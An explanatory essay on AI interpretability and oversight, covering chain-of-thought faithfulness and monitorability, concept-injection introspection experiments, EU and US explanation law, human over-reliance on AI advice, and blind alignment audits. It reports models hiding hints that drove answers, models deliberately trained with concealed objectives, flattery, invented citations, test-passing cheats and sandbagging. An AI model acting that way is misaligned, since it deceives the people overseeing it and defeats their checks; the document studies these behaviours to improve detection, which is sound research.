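In 2025, Anthropic researchers ran the test with six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of cases, and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, in 39 per cent. Reasoning that left the hint out tended to be longer than reasoning that included it, so the omissions weren't just due to brevity.

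Young used the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight models and found higher rates of acknowledgement. Of 10,276 answers that moved to the hinted option, 69.7 per cent came with an acknowledgement of the hint. The lowest rate was 39.7 per cent, for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash, and the highest was 89.9 per cent, for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size made little difference, and two models with 32 billion parameters had rates of 56.3 and 81.0 per cent.

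The type of hint mattered more, and so did the way Young decided what counted as an acknowledgement:

| Hint | Judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | Keywords first, then other AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose C in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes the answer is C | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains an answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects C | 77.7% | 80.6% |
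| Someone got C from the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The keyword method accepted any reasoning with a phrase like "the professor believes", while Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. The two methods probably differ so much on the professor hint because some reasoning mentions the professor and then presents C as the model's own conclusion. A reader would know that the model had seen the hint, but might wrongly believe that it would have picked C anyway.

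For the same reason, the rise from 25 per cent to about 70 per cent does not show that newer models are more open about their reasons. DeepSeek R1 scored 39 per cent in Anthropic's test and 74.8 per cent in Young's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a looser definition of acknowledgement, and possible changes to the model.

People who see only the final answer learn much less. A keyword search found the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it. That may be too strong, because a keyword search can't show whether a model hid the hint or just left it out, as answers are usually short summaries. The effect is the same either way for users of closed models,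 who may never see the reasoning.

The test also has a problem with chance. A model that is unsure between B and C might have switched if the added sentence had been about the weather, and reasoning that leaves out the hint would then be correct. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, deal with this by running each question 30 times with the hint and 30 times without it. Suppose the model picks C in 24 of the runs with the hint and 3 of the runs without it. The effect of the hint is

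$$\frac{24}{30} - \frac{3}{30} = 0.8 - 0.1 = 0.7$$

and the hint accounts for 0.7 / 0.8, or 87.5 per cent, of the times the model picked C after seeing it. For the remaining 12.5 per cent, there may be nothing to acknowledge.

Guan and colleagues also use one set of runs to choose the questions on which a hint works and another to measure the result. If they used the same runs for both, they would include questions where the hint had only seemed to work by luck. Before this correction, one of their tests appeared to show reasoning becoming less informative late in a model's training, when in fact the model had almost stopped reacting to what they put in the prompt.

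Even a perfect score would cover only one cause of the answer. If the model cites the professor in its reasoning as a cause of its answer, a person learns that removing the professor from the prompt might change the output, but the rest of the reasoning could still be unfaithful.

### When a model has to write its reasoning down

Models can often answer multiple-choice questions without writing any reasoning first, so when they do write a chain of thought, it may only justify an answer they would have given anyway. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that harder tasks are different because the model can't do them without writing out its reasoning. Scott Emmons and colleagues made a similar argument the same year.

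A transformer with 32 layers can carry out at most 32 layers' worth of successive steps before it produces a token. Within a run, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so a later layer's result can reach the first layer only through the token the model writes. If a calculation needs more successive steps than the layers allow, the model has to write some of the intermediate results into the text.

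People may not be able to understand the text a model writes as it reasons, since the model could in principle give words private meanings. Korbak and colleagues think current models mostly use words in their ordinary sense because they learned from human writing. The text may also leave out something relevant, since a model may need to write down only part of a calculation and can do the rest in its activations.

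Guan and colleagues argue that a reader doesn't need to see every step of a model's reasoning. If a model doing long multiplication leaves out the step 2 × 2 = 4, its stated reasoning is not completely faithful, but anyone who knows the multiplication table can still follow it. They therefore measure *monitorability*, which is how well a monitor (a person or a second model) can predict some property of a model's behaviour from the information available to the monitor. This is a lower standard than identifying the mechanism behind an answer, but it is much easier to test.

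OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 such tests. Some add a hint. Others use problems with only a few possible solutions, such as a piece of maths that needs a certain theorem, and check whether the monitor can tell which one the model used. A third group asks the monitor about something researchers can measure in the output, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task. In its basic form, the score multiplies two rates:

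$$\text{score} = \text{share of real cases flagged} \times \text{share of other cases cleared}$$

A monitor that flags 90 per cent of cheating and clears 80 per cent of honest work scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 0 because it clears no honest work.

In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only the model's actions and final answers, and they did better still when the chain of thought was longer. One exception was a test of whether a model's reasoning shows that it is telling users what they want to hear, where scores were very low. OpenAI also found that a small model that reasons at length can match a larger one that reasons briefly while being easier to monitor, though it uses more computing time.

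A chain of thought can be useful evidence even if it is not a faithful record. How useful it is depends on the model. In the newest results, from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), monitors got less information from the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra than from that of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Astra writes shorter reasoning and more often writes almost none. When OpenAI compared reasoning of the same length, most but not all of the gap disappeared. In one test with health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning gave grounds that seemed independent of that opinion. Astra's final answers, however, cited the opinion more often than Sol's did.

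The UK government's AI Security Institute tested how much mathematics Astra can do without writing any reasoning. It reported the result as a *time horizon*, which is how long people take to solve problems that the model gets right half the time. Astra's was 30.9 minutes and Sol's was 3.6. The institute warns that Astra's figure may be too high if some of the problems were in its training data. If the figure is roughly right, fewer tasks now require a model to write out its reasoning, and the argument from the number of layers applies to less of what models do. The institute also found that Astra's written reasoning was generally understandable but compressed, with more unclear phrases.

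Korbak and colleagues warned in 2025 that models' reasoning might not stay readable. Models might drift away from ordinary language as developers scaled up training, and new architectures might carry out long reasoning in lists of numbers without producing text. Training pressure on the reasoning text can also make it less informative. They asked developers to measure how well models' reasoning can be monitored, publish the results, and consider them when deciding how to train a model and whether to release it. The system card for Astra shows why such measurements are useful, since someone who read a few of the model's longer chains of thought might not have noticed a decline.

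### Explanations that people and models give afterwards

People also give unreliable accounts of their own reasons. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who examined four pairs of stockings and picked the one they thought was best. The pairs were identical, but the shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked why, none mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

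In some psychology experiments, as in hint experiments on models, researchers show that something affects a choice, then check whether the explanation mentions it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often have little access to the processes behind their judgements, and instead infer what could plausibly have caused them. In other experiments, observers who had only read about the situation gave much the same reasons as the people who had been in it. A language model is trained on many human explanations, so it could easily produce a plausible one in the same way.

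In 1980, the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon qualified this conclusion, arguing that people's reports are more reliable when they think aloud during a task than when they reconstruct their reasoning later. This loosely resembles the difference between a model's chain of thought and an explanation requested afterwards. Researchers can test a model more thoroughly than they can test a shopper, because they can run the model again on the same question without it remembering the first attempt.

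OpenAI tested after-the-fact explanations by asking the model a follow-up question once it had answered, such as whether it had used the hint in a meaningful way. The original prompt, reasoning and answer stayed in the conversation, and the model then produced new reasoning and a reply. Monitors that could read the new reasoning did better than before, especially when the model had reasoned little the first time. Monitors that could read only the reply improved less, so the reply was less informative than the reasoning the model wrote before it. These results are preliminary because OpenAI tried only a few ways of asking.

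When a model explains an earlier answer, it may have more to draw on than the visible text, because attention can use activations at earlier positions, and those may contain information that never reached the text. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models use this information. He inserted the word "bread" as the model's reply where it made no sense, then asked about it. Claude Opus 4.1 described the word as an accident. But when he also added a direction for "bread" to the activations before the reply, the model described it as intentional.

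The visible conversation was the same in both cases, so the change in the explanation must have come from the activations. This means that some after-the-fact explanations depend on the model's earlier internal states. But the second explanation was false, because Lindsey had chosen the word, so an account can draw on real internal states and still be wrong about why something happened.

### Inserting a concept and asking what the model notices

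Lindsey's main experiment, which Anthropic first published in October 2025, asks about the model's internal state directly. It works as follows:

1. Record the model's activation just before it responds to "Tell me about dust", and subtract its average activation for the same request with other words. The difference is a direction for "dust".
2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so in half the trials. Then ask whether it detects one and what it is about.
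3. Add the direction to the residual stream at one layer while the model processes the question and replies.
4. Count a success only if the reply is coherent, reports an injected thought, names the right concept, and reports the thought before mentioning the concept. Otherwise the model could have worked out the answer by reading its own words.

The most successful models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, did this in about 20 per cent of trials when the injection was at the best strength and in the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. They never reported an injection in the 100 trials without one.

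A "yes" from these models was therefore much better evidence than a "no". Suppose a researcher runs 200 trials and injects a concept in half of them. If the model detects 20 of the injections and answers "no" in the other 180 trials, 80 of those "no" answers, or 44 per cent, are wrong.

Lindsey tested two less interesting explanations for the model's reports of injected concepts. The first was that injecting a concept might simply make the model more likely to answer yes. He injected the same concepts while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no, and the model did not answer yes more often. The second was that the injection might make the model more likely to talk about the concept, such as dust, and that reporting a thought was the easiest way to do so. He therefore told the model that if it detected nothing, it could talk about a concept of its choice. It still detected the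 injection in 18 per cent of 50 trials.

He also injected random directions. These had to be stronger to have any effect, and the model reported them in only 9 of 100 trials. The words it named, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", followed no clear pattern. The model may have correctly detected something unusual and made up the rest. The experiment also can't confirm details in the successful reports, such as a claim that the concept felt as if someone had turned on a light, so the model may have made those up too.

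In one failure, after a direction for "ocean" was added, the model denied detecting a thought and then wrote, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The concept had affected the model's output even though the model did not report it.

*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, suggests that such denials depend heavily on the prompt. The study injected concepts into the earlier context of a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, which by default detected only 0.3 per cent of them. When the model was given a document arguing that AI can introspect, the rate rose to 39.9 per cent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 per cent. The logit lens showed signs of detection inside the model even when it denied noticing anything, though these signs weakened in the last layers. A denial may therefore reflect how the model has learned to talk about itself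 more than what its activations contain.

A model may be able to tell that a concept was injected without being able to say which one. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected one of nine concepts into a model and measured how much information its reports gave about which concept it was. The result rose from 0.61 bits to 1.05, but with nine equally likely concepts, a perfect report would give about 3.2 bits.

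Even a model that named every injected concept might not be able to explain its answers. To name a concept, it only has to detect an unusual activation and find a word for it. Explaining an answer also requires determining whether the answer depended on that concept. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read passages in Spanish, for example, "Spanish" appeared in the Jacobian lens whether or not the model was using it for the task. Researchers could ask the model which of its answers depended on that concept, then swap "Spanish" for "French" and check whether those were the answers that changed.

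## When is a person's review of an AI decision meaningful?

Banks, employers and public bodies already use AI systems to help make decisions about people, even though explanations of those systems are incomplete and a model's explanation of its own output may be false. Several laws give the people affected a right to an explanation, or require that a human be able to overrule the system. These rules assume that people can use an explanation to recognise a bad decision, but in many experiments explanations have done little to help people do so.

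### The right to an explanation in European law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision.

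An organisation can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. Under guidelines that European data-protection authorities adopted in 2018, human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held in 2023 that a credit score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it, according to a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects about automated decisions*.

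People subject to such decisions are entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". For the applicant in the loan example, that might mean the network's 10,000 weights, the one-line formula or a sentence about her credit card.

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, deals with this question. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because a credit agency's automated assessment found that she was not creditworthy. The Austrian data-protection authority ordered the agency to explain the assessment, but the agency argued that its method was a trade secret. All it had told CK about the method was that certain social and demographic data counted equally. The information it sent her also indicated that her credit standing was very good, which contradicted the assessment.

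An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought CK should get her data, the formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so she could check the explanation.

The CJEU instead held that CK has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form she can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The agency can't refuse to explain its method because it is complex, but it doesn't have to disclose the whole algorithm. The CJEU suggested that it could be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result.

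When a trade secret is at stake, the agency must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the interests on both sides. The CJEU held that EU law does not allow Austria's rule, which generally denied people access in such cases.

By this standard, a printout of the loan network's weights would fail because the applicant could not understand it. "Your income was too low" would also fail, because it does not describe the procedure actually applied. "If you had been using 47 per cent of your limit, you would have got the loan" is close to what the CJEU suggested. It would help her reapply, but she would have trouble checking that it was true. The expert's list of other people's scores was meant to let her check, but the CJEU lets a regulator or court decide how much of such information she may see.

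### The EU AI Act and the American duty to give reasons

The EU's AI Act has stricter rules for systems it classes as high-risk, which include many used in credit assessment, employment, education and law enforcement. Article 13 requires developers to design these systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output, and to supply instructions that describe each system's accuracy and limits.

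Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output" (the Act, quoted in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, 2026).

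Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives a person affected by a decision the right to a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it also covers decisions that a human makes with the system's help.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. Leaseurope, a trade association, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. Article 86 is in a separate chapter of the Act, but it covers only decisions that rely on high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect until the rules defining those systems apply.

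The United States has an older and narrower duty. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses an application must give the applicant the specific main reasons or tell them that they can ask for these. The lender cannot just say that the applicant fell short of the qualifying score. The bank in the loan example would have to name the applicant's card use and new account, but not explain how these factors affected the score.

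### People who take advice from language models

Article 14 assumes that people can avoid relying too much on a system. Recent experiments suggest this is difficult for people who never find out whether the system was right.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and facts. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. The assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group.

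When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they learned which assistant to trust, following the reliable one 67 per cent of the time and the unreliable one 21 per cent. Without this feedback, they followed the always-wrong assistant more often (48 per cent of the time) than the always-right one (38 per cent). In another experiment, participants who got feedback still followed AI advisers more often (83 per cent of the time) than human ones (65 per cent).

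The researchers had chosen hard questions. In a pilot study, students got 47 per cent right, slightly worse than guessing, so participants had little knowledge to set against the assistant's arguments. People who know a subject well should do better. But many reviewers get no feedback. A bank never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan, so an employee who reviews refusals can't learn from experience how often the network wrongly rejects people.

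Showing people a model's reasoning might give them something to check. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people GPT-5's reasoning in six formats, and planted a single mistake in some of the texts. Participants preferred formats that set out a plan or divided the problem into parts, but they were better at finding mistakes in a plain chain of thought. The formats they preferred also led them to flag correct reasoning as wrong more often, and to trust the reasoning highly with little willingness to check it.

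In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested people who could follow an explanation but mostly could not solve the problem themselves. The participants had finished high school, and the problems came from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each of the 125 participants judged eight answers by DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement.

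| What people saw besides the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes people accept answers whether or not they are right. The table does not support this for the model's full reasoning, which made people accept more right answers but almost exactly as many wrong ones as they did without it. The claim fits the one-sided argument better, though that raised acceptance of wrong answers by only about four percentage points. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so chance could easily explain differences of this size, as well as the seven-point improvement from arguments on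 both sides.

Participants also rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They rated the one-sided arguments highest, finding 83 per cent of them helpful, compared with 56.5 per cent for the full reasoning. But a different model, DeepSeek V3, not R1, had written those arguments after seeing R1's answers.

### How a reviewer can make decisions worse

A reviewer can catch the AI's mistakes but can also overturn decisions that were right. Suppose the AI is right in a share $a$ of yes-or-no cases, and the reviewer accepts a share $r$ of its right answers and a share $w$ of its wrong ones. After the review, the share of correct decisions is

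$$a\,r + (1-a)(1-w)$$

The review improves on the AI alone only if the reviewer catches more mistakes than they introduce:

$$(1-a)(1-w) > a\,(1-r)$$

People who read R1's full reasoning had $r = 0.75$ and $w = 0.54$. With an AI that is right half the time, as in the experiment, they would make about 60 per cent of decisions correctly, which is better than the AI's 50. If they reviewed an AI that is right 90 per cent of the time in the same way, they would make 72 per cent correctly, which is worse than the AI alone. Their review would improve on the AI only if the AI were right less than about 65 per cent of the time. This isn't a forecast, because people would probably accept more answers from a better AI. But if they accepted every answer, the review would change no decisions.

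Reviewers do better when they know something the AI doesn't. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, recruited 1,626 people for tasks they could do themselves, such as deciding whether a beer review was positive. The researchers chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as a person. On the beer reviews, people working alone got 82 per cent right and the AI got 84. People who saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence got 89 per cent, so the people and the AI were correcting some of each other's mistakes.

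Adding an explanation did not improve people's accuracy. When the AI also highlighted the words behind its answer, people got 88 per cent right, which was not significantly different from the 89 per cent they got right without the highlighting. The same was true for book reviews and for logic questions from a law school entrance exam, where the explanations were short written arguments.

The averages combine two opposite effects. Explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and, on the beer reviews and logic questions, less accurate when it was wrong. But on the book reviews, people who saw the explanations did about 5 per cent better when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of its mistakes there were easy to spot, so participants learned to rely on it less.

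### Can people use a model they can see?

All these explanations could have misled people about the model. A simple model with a readable formula avoids that problem. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether such a model makes people better judges. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some saw a formula with two inputs, some saw one with eight, and others saw only the predictions. Everyone saw the same predictions for the ten ordinary apartments in the test.

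People who saw the two-input formula were much better at guessing what the model would predict. The test statistics from the first experiment, with 1,250 people, imply an advantage of about 0.9 standard deviations. But people who saw the formula followed the model's predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-input model as a black box, even though following the model would have made their estimates more accurate.

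Seeing the formula also made people worse at catching a mistake. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it gave far too high a price for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see a formula corrected this price less than people who couldn't. The difference was about 0.2 standard deviations, and about 0.3 when the researchers repeated the experiment with lower prices.

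The likely reason is that the formula took up people's attention. In a later experiment, the researchers added a note saying that the apartment was unusual, and the difference nearly disappeared. People who saw a formula also did better in an experiment where they had to write down their own estimates before seeing the model.

Predicting a model's outputs is harder when people see explanations of individual outputs instead of the whole formula. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The students predicted the outputs of two neural networks before and after seeing explanations. One network classified film reviews, and the other classified people's incomes from census data. The students made predictions for new inputs and for edited versions of inputs they had seen, so the study measured the first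 two of the four abilities.

Two of the five methods gave a clear benefit. LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one input, raised the students' accuracy on the census data from about 71 per cent by 11 percentage points, with a margin of error of 9 points. A method that compares each input with a typical example raised their accuracy on edited inputs from 63 per cent by 10 points, with a similar margin. But these were the only significant results in 20 comparisons, and about one significant result would be expected by chance. The students' ratings of an explanation's quality did not predict how much it helped them with edited inputs.

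Experts can have similar problems. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists use attribution tools on a model with six planted problems. In one, the researchers had changed the age of a tenth of the high earners in the data to 38, which made the predicted chance of a high income jump at that age. Only four of the 11 noticed anything wrong. One participant saw the jump and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, the participants found 2.5 of the six problems but rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

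Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists and gave about half of them charts that falsely showed the least important inputs as the most important. This group had less confidence in the model than the others did, but they were no more likely to mention suspicions and rated the model about as ready for use.

### Where explanations help, and the case for simple models

Explanations can help when they show people where a model is likely to go wrong. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested charts that showed people a model's possible ethnic bias as they made parole decisions, and found that their decisions became fairer. Knowing about such a bias gives a person a specific reason to doubt certain recommendations, which an argument for those recommendations does not.

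Over-reliance can also be slight. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people checking details in the paperwork for debt cases, such as the debtor's address and the date of the last payment. When the AI was wrong, people who had its help were only slightly less accurate than people working alone, possibly because reviewers can check such details against the documents.

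Several earlier studies also reported that explanations made people more accurate. Bansal and colleagues object that in nearly all of them, the AI alone would have done better than people did with its help. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51 per cent of the time by themselves and about 75 per cent with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87 per cent of the time. The objection is a good one if only accuracy matters, but if the law requires a human to make the decision, an improvement from 51 to 75 per cent is still valuable.

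Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that organisations should use models people can read for high-stakes decisions, rather than use complex models and try to explain them afterwards. Her main reason is that such an explanation may misrepresent the model, so anyone relying on it has to trust both the explanation and the model. She also disputes that simple models are less accurate, at least for data in tables with meaningful columns.

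Rudin's best-known example is predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. COMPAS, a commercial tool that some American courts use, draws on more than a hundred questions. Rudin and her colleagues found three rules that were about as accurate as COMPAS on data from one Florida county. The rules predict a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three.

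One reply is that this approach can't replace language models, because nobody has a short list of rules that can answer questions in English. Another is that even supposedly readable models become harder for people to follow as they grow. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,000 people to work out the outputs of such models and predict the effects of small changes. Their accuracy fell as the number of calculations increased.

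The apartment experiments are also evidence against assuming that a readable model makes its users more alert, but they don't refute Rudin. An analyst who reads "$350,000 per bathroom" before anyone uses the model can foresee that it will overprice apartments with too many bathrooms. A black box would not let the analyst foresee this. The survey by Kaur and colleagues also gives Rudin some support, since data scientists read the charts of a model designed to be readable more accurately than charts explaining a complex one. Rudin's advice is right for the invented bank, which could replace the network with the one-line formula without changing anyone's score, and give every applicant an exact explanation.

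### What a reviewer needs

Suppose the loan applicant asks for a human review, and her low score comes from the earlier error, where the credit agency recorded only half her card limit. An employee who sees only the score and its explanation will find nothing wrong, because the explanation correctly describes what the network did with the wrong data. To find the mistake, the employee needs *access* to evidence from outside the system, such as a statement from the card company, and needs to give the applicant a chance to point out the error.

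The employee also needs *time* to compare the two. Someone who reviews 100 files in an eight-hour day has less than five minutes for each. The apartment experiments suggest that the employee should spend part of this time forming a view before looking at the score.

*Competence* includes knowing enough about the subject to disagree with the system for good reasons. Reviewers who know the subject can still be misled. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a study in which dermatologists became less accurate when an AI showed them a wrong answer. The book recommends training reviewers on cases where the system is known to be wrong. This training would also give them some of the feedback that helped participants in the study by Jones and colleagues.

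A reviewer needs *authority* to overrule the system in practice as well as on paper. If the bank judges employees by how many files they close, each reversal takes time and may count against them. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* suggests asking whether reviewers can change any output or only those in a few predefined situations.

Finally, the reviewer needs an explanation of the particular decision. If the employee were told that the applicant lost 40 points because she was using 50 per cent of her limit, they would know which figure to check. A general description of how the bank assesses credit risk would not help them do this. The employee does not need to know which hidden unit subtracted the points. Of the four abilities, the most useful here are saying what would change the output and knowing where the explanation stops holding.

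Even if all five conditions hold, the bank can't assume that its reviews work. It could test them by adding files with planted mistakes to the employees' ordinary work. Suppose the employees catch 20 per cent of the planted mistakes and overturn 2 per cent of the network's correct decisions. If the network is right 95 per cent of the time, reviewing every file corrects 1 per cent of all decisions and introduces mistakes into 1.9 per cent.

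*Beyond accuracy* (2026) points out that human oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers. The bank could send them only files with unusual or disputed data. If the network is right about only 80 per cent of those, the same employees would correct 4 per cent of the decisions they review and change 1.6 per cent from right to wrong.

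## Can inspection find a fault that nobody has pointed out?

Researchers can test ways of inspecting AI models by planting faults in the models. In a *blind audit*, or auditing game, one team trains a hidden fault into a language model, and another team tries to find it without knowing what it is. The first team can score the second because it knows the answer. The auditors have to start without a particular word to look for, unlike someone who searches a model's middle layers for "spider".

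### The model with 47 odd habits

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known audit. As Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe it, the target was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that had been given a hidden objective in two stages of training. The first stage trained the model on invented documents about a supposed Oxford study of *reward models*, which score a language model's answers during training. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as favoring recipes with chocolate and disfavoring advice to see a doctor. The second stage trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so.

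An auditor who noticed that the model put chocolate in every recipe had found only a symptom. To win, the auditor had to work out that the model did whatever it had learned would score highly with reward models, which was what its habits had in common.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams of people tried to find a fault that nobody had pointed out to them, and three succeeded. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that some of the successful teams had used interpretability tools productively. But four results are too few to measure how much the tools helped, and people who have learned the answer can't repeat the test.

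### How much the internal tools added

AI agents can play the game any number of times. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), researchers gave the same model to an agent that could chat with it, search its training data and use interpretability tools. The agent found the objective in 13 per cent of runs. It often fixated on its first ideas, and when the researchers pooled the findings of many agents, the success rate rose to 42 per cent. Interpretability and data search were both key to finding the objective. The researchers had also used this game to develop the agent, so its success rates may be lower on unfamiliar models.

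The agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, but not with one trained on data without those documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the first autoencoder may have worked mainly as a complicated way to search the training data.

They therefore repeated the game in 2026 with tools trained only on general text. Anthropic reports that agents without access to the training data won 12 to 15 per cent of the time when they had a natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in English. Without the autoencoder, they won less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read the descriptions of the model's activations, and found the habit described as a known bias of reward models.

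There are two reasons for caution about this result. The part of the autoencoder that writes the descriptions started as a copy of the audited model, so it had also learned about the Oxford study. Its descriptions might mention the study because of what it had learned rather than what a particular activation contains. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also changed the earlier grading rules to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals, because the old rules undervalued reports that used it. But the change favours the tool they were testing.

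When agents could search only the documents from the first stage of training, they did well with search alone, and the autoencoder did not improve their results. They did worse when they could search all the training data, because they expected the problem to come from the later stages and looked mainly there. Here the autoencoder did improve their results. So inspecting activations helped most when the agents could not find the relevant documents, either because they had no access or because they looked in the wrong place. Without access to the documents, at least 85 per cent of audits still failed.

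### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

A test with one planted objective can't show which tools work in general. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety, or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents that described it. The researchers then trained all the models not to confess to the behaviour, using examples of replies that didn't reveal it. For half of the models, they also penalised confessions.

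An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could chat with the model in every run. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Uses internals | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| A second model writes many raw texts for the target to continue | No | 58.0% |
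| A second model sets up many chats in which the target writes the user's next message | No | 53.2% |
| A second model writes many openings that the target's reply must continue | No | 51.6% |
| Steering the target's activations towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The study included five tools that use a model's internals: sparse autoencoders, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. On models trained on documents without a penalty for confessing, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On the corresponding models trained on conversations, they made almost no difference. On models trained with the penalty, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Over all 56 models, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

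A tool can lower the success rate by distracting the agent. Steering towards honesty, for example, often made models admit to faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated. An agent may also fail to use good evidence. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed only the specified tests. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

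In other cases a tool made a large difference. For one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. But it also found the behaviour in 15 runs with the generated openings, which need no access to internals. The results show that giving an auditor evidence from the activations does not ensure that it finds the fault. That evidence may still be good, since a more capable investigator than Haiku 4.5 might get more from the internal tools.

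### Audits that include harmless models

Every model in AuditBench had a planted behaviour, so the agent never had to decide whether there was anything to find. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a harder game at the UK's AI Security Institute, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Two of their five models sandbagged, meaning they hid an ability during a test. The other three were harmless but could have odd habits meant to mislead the auditors.

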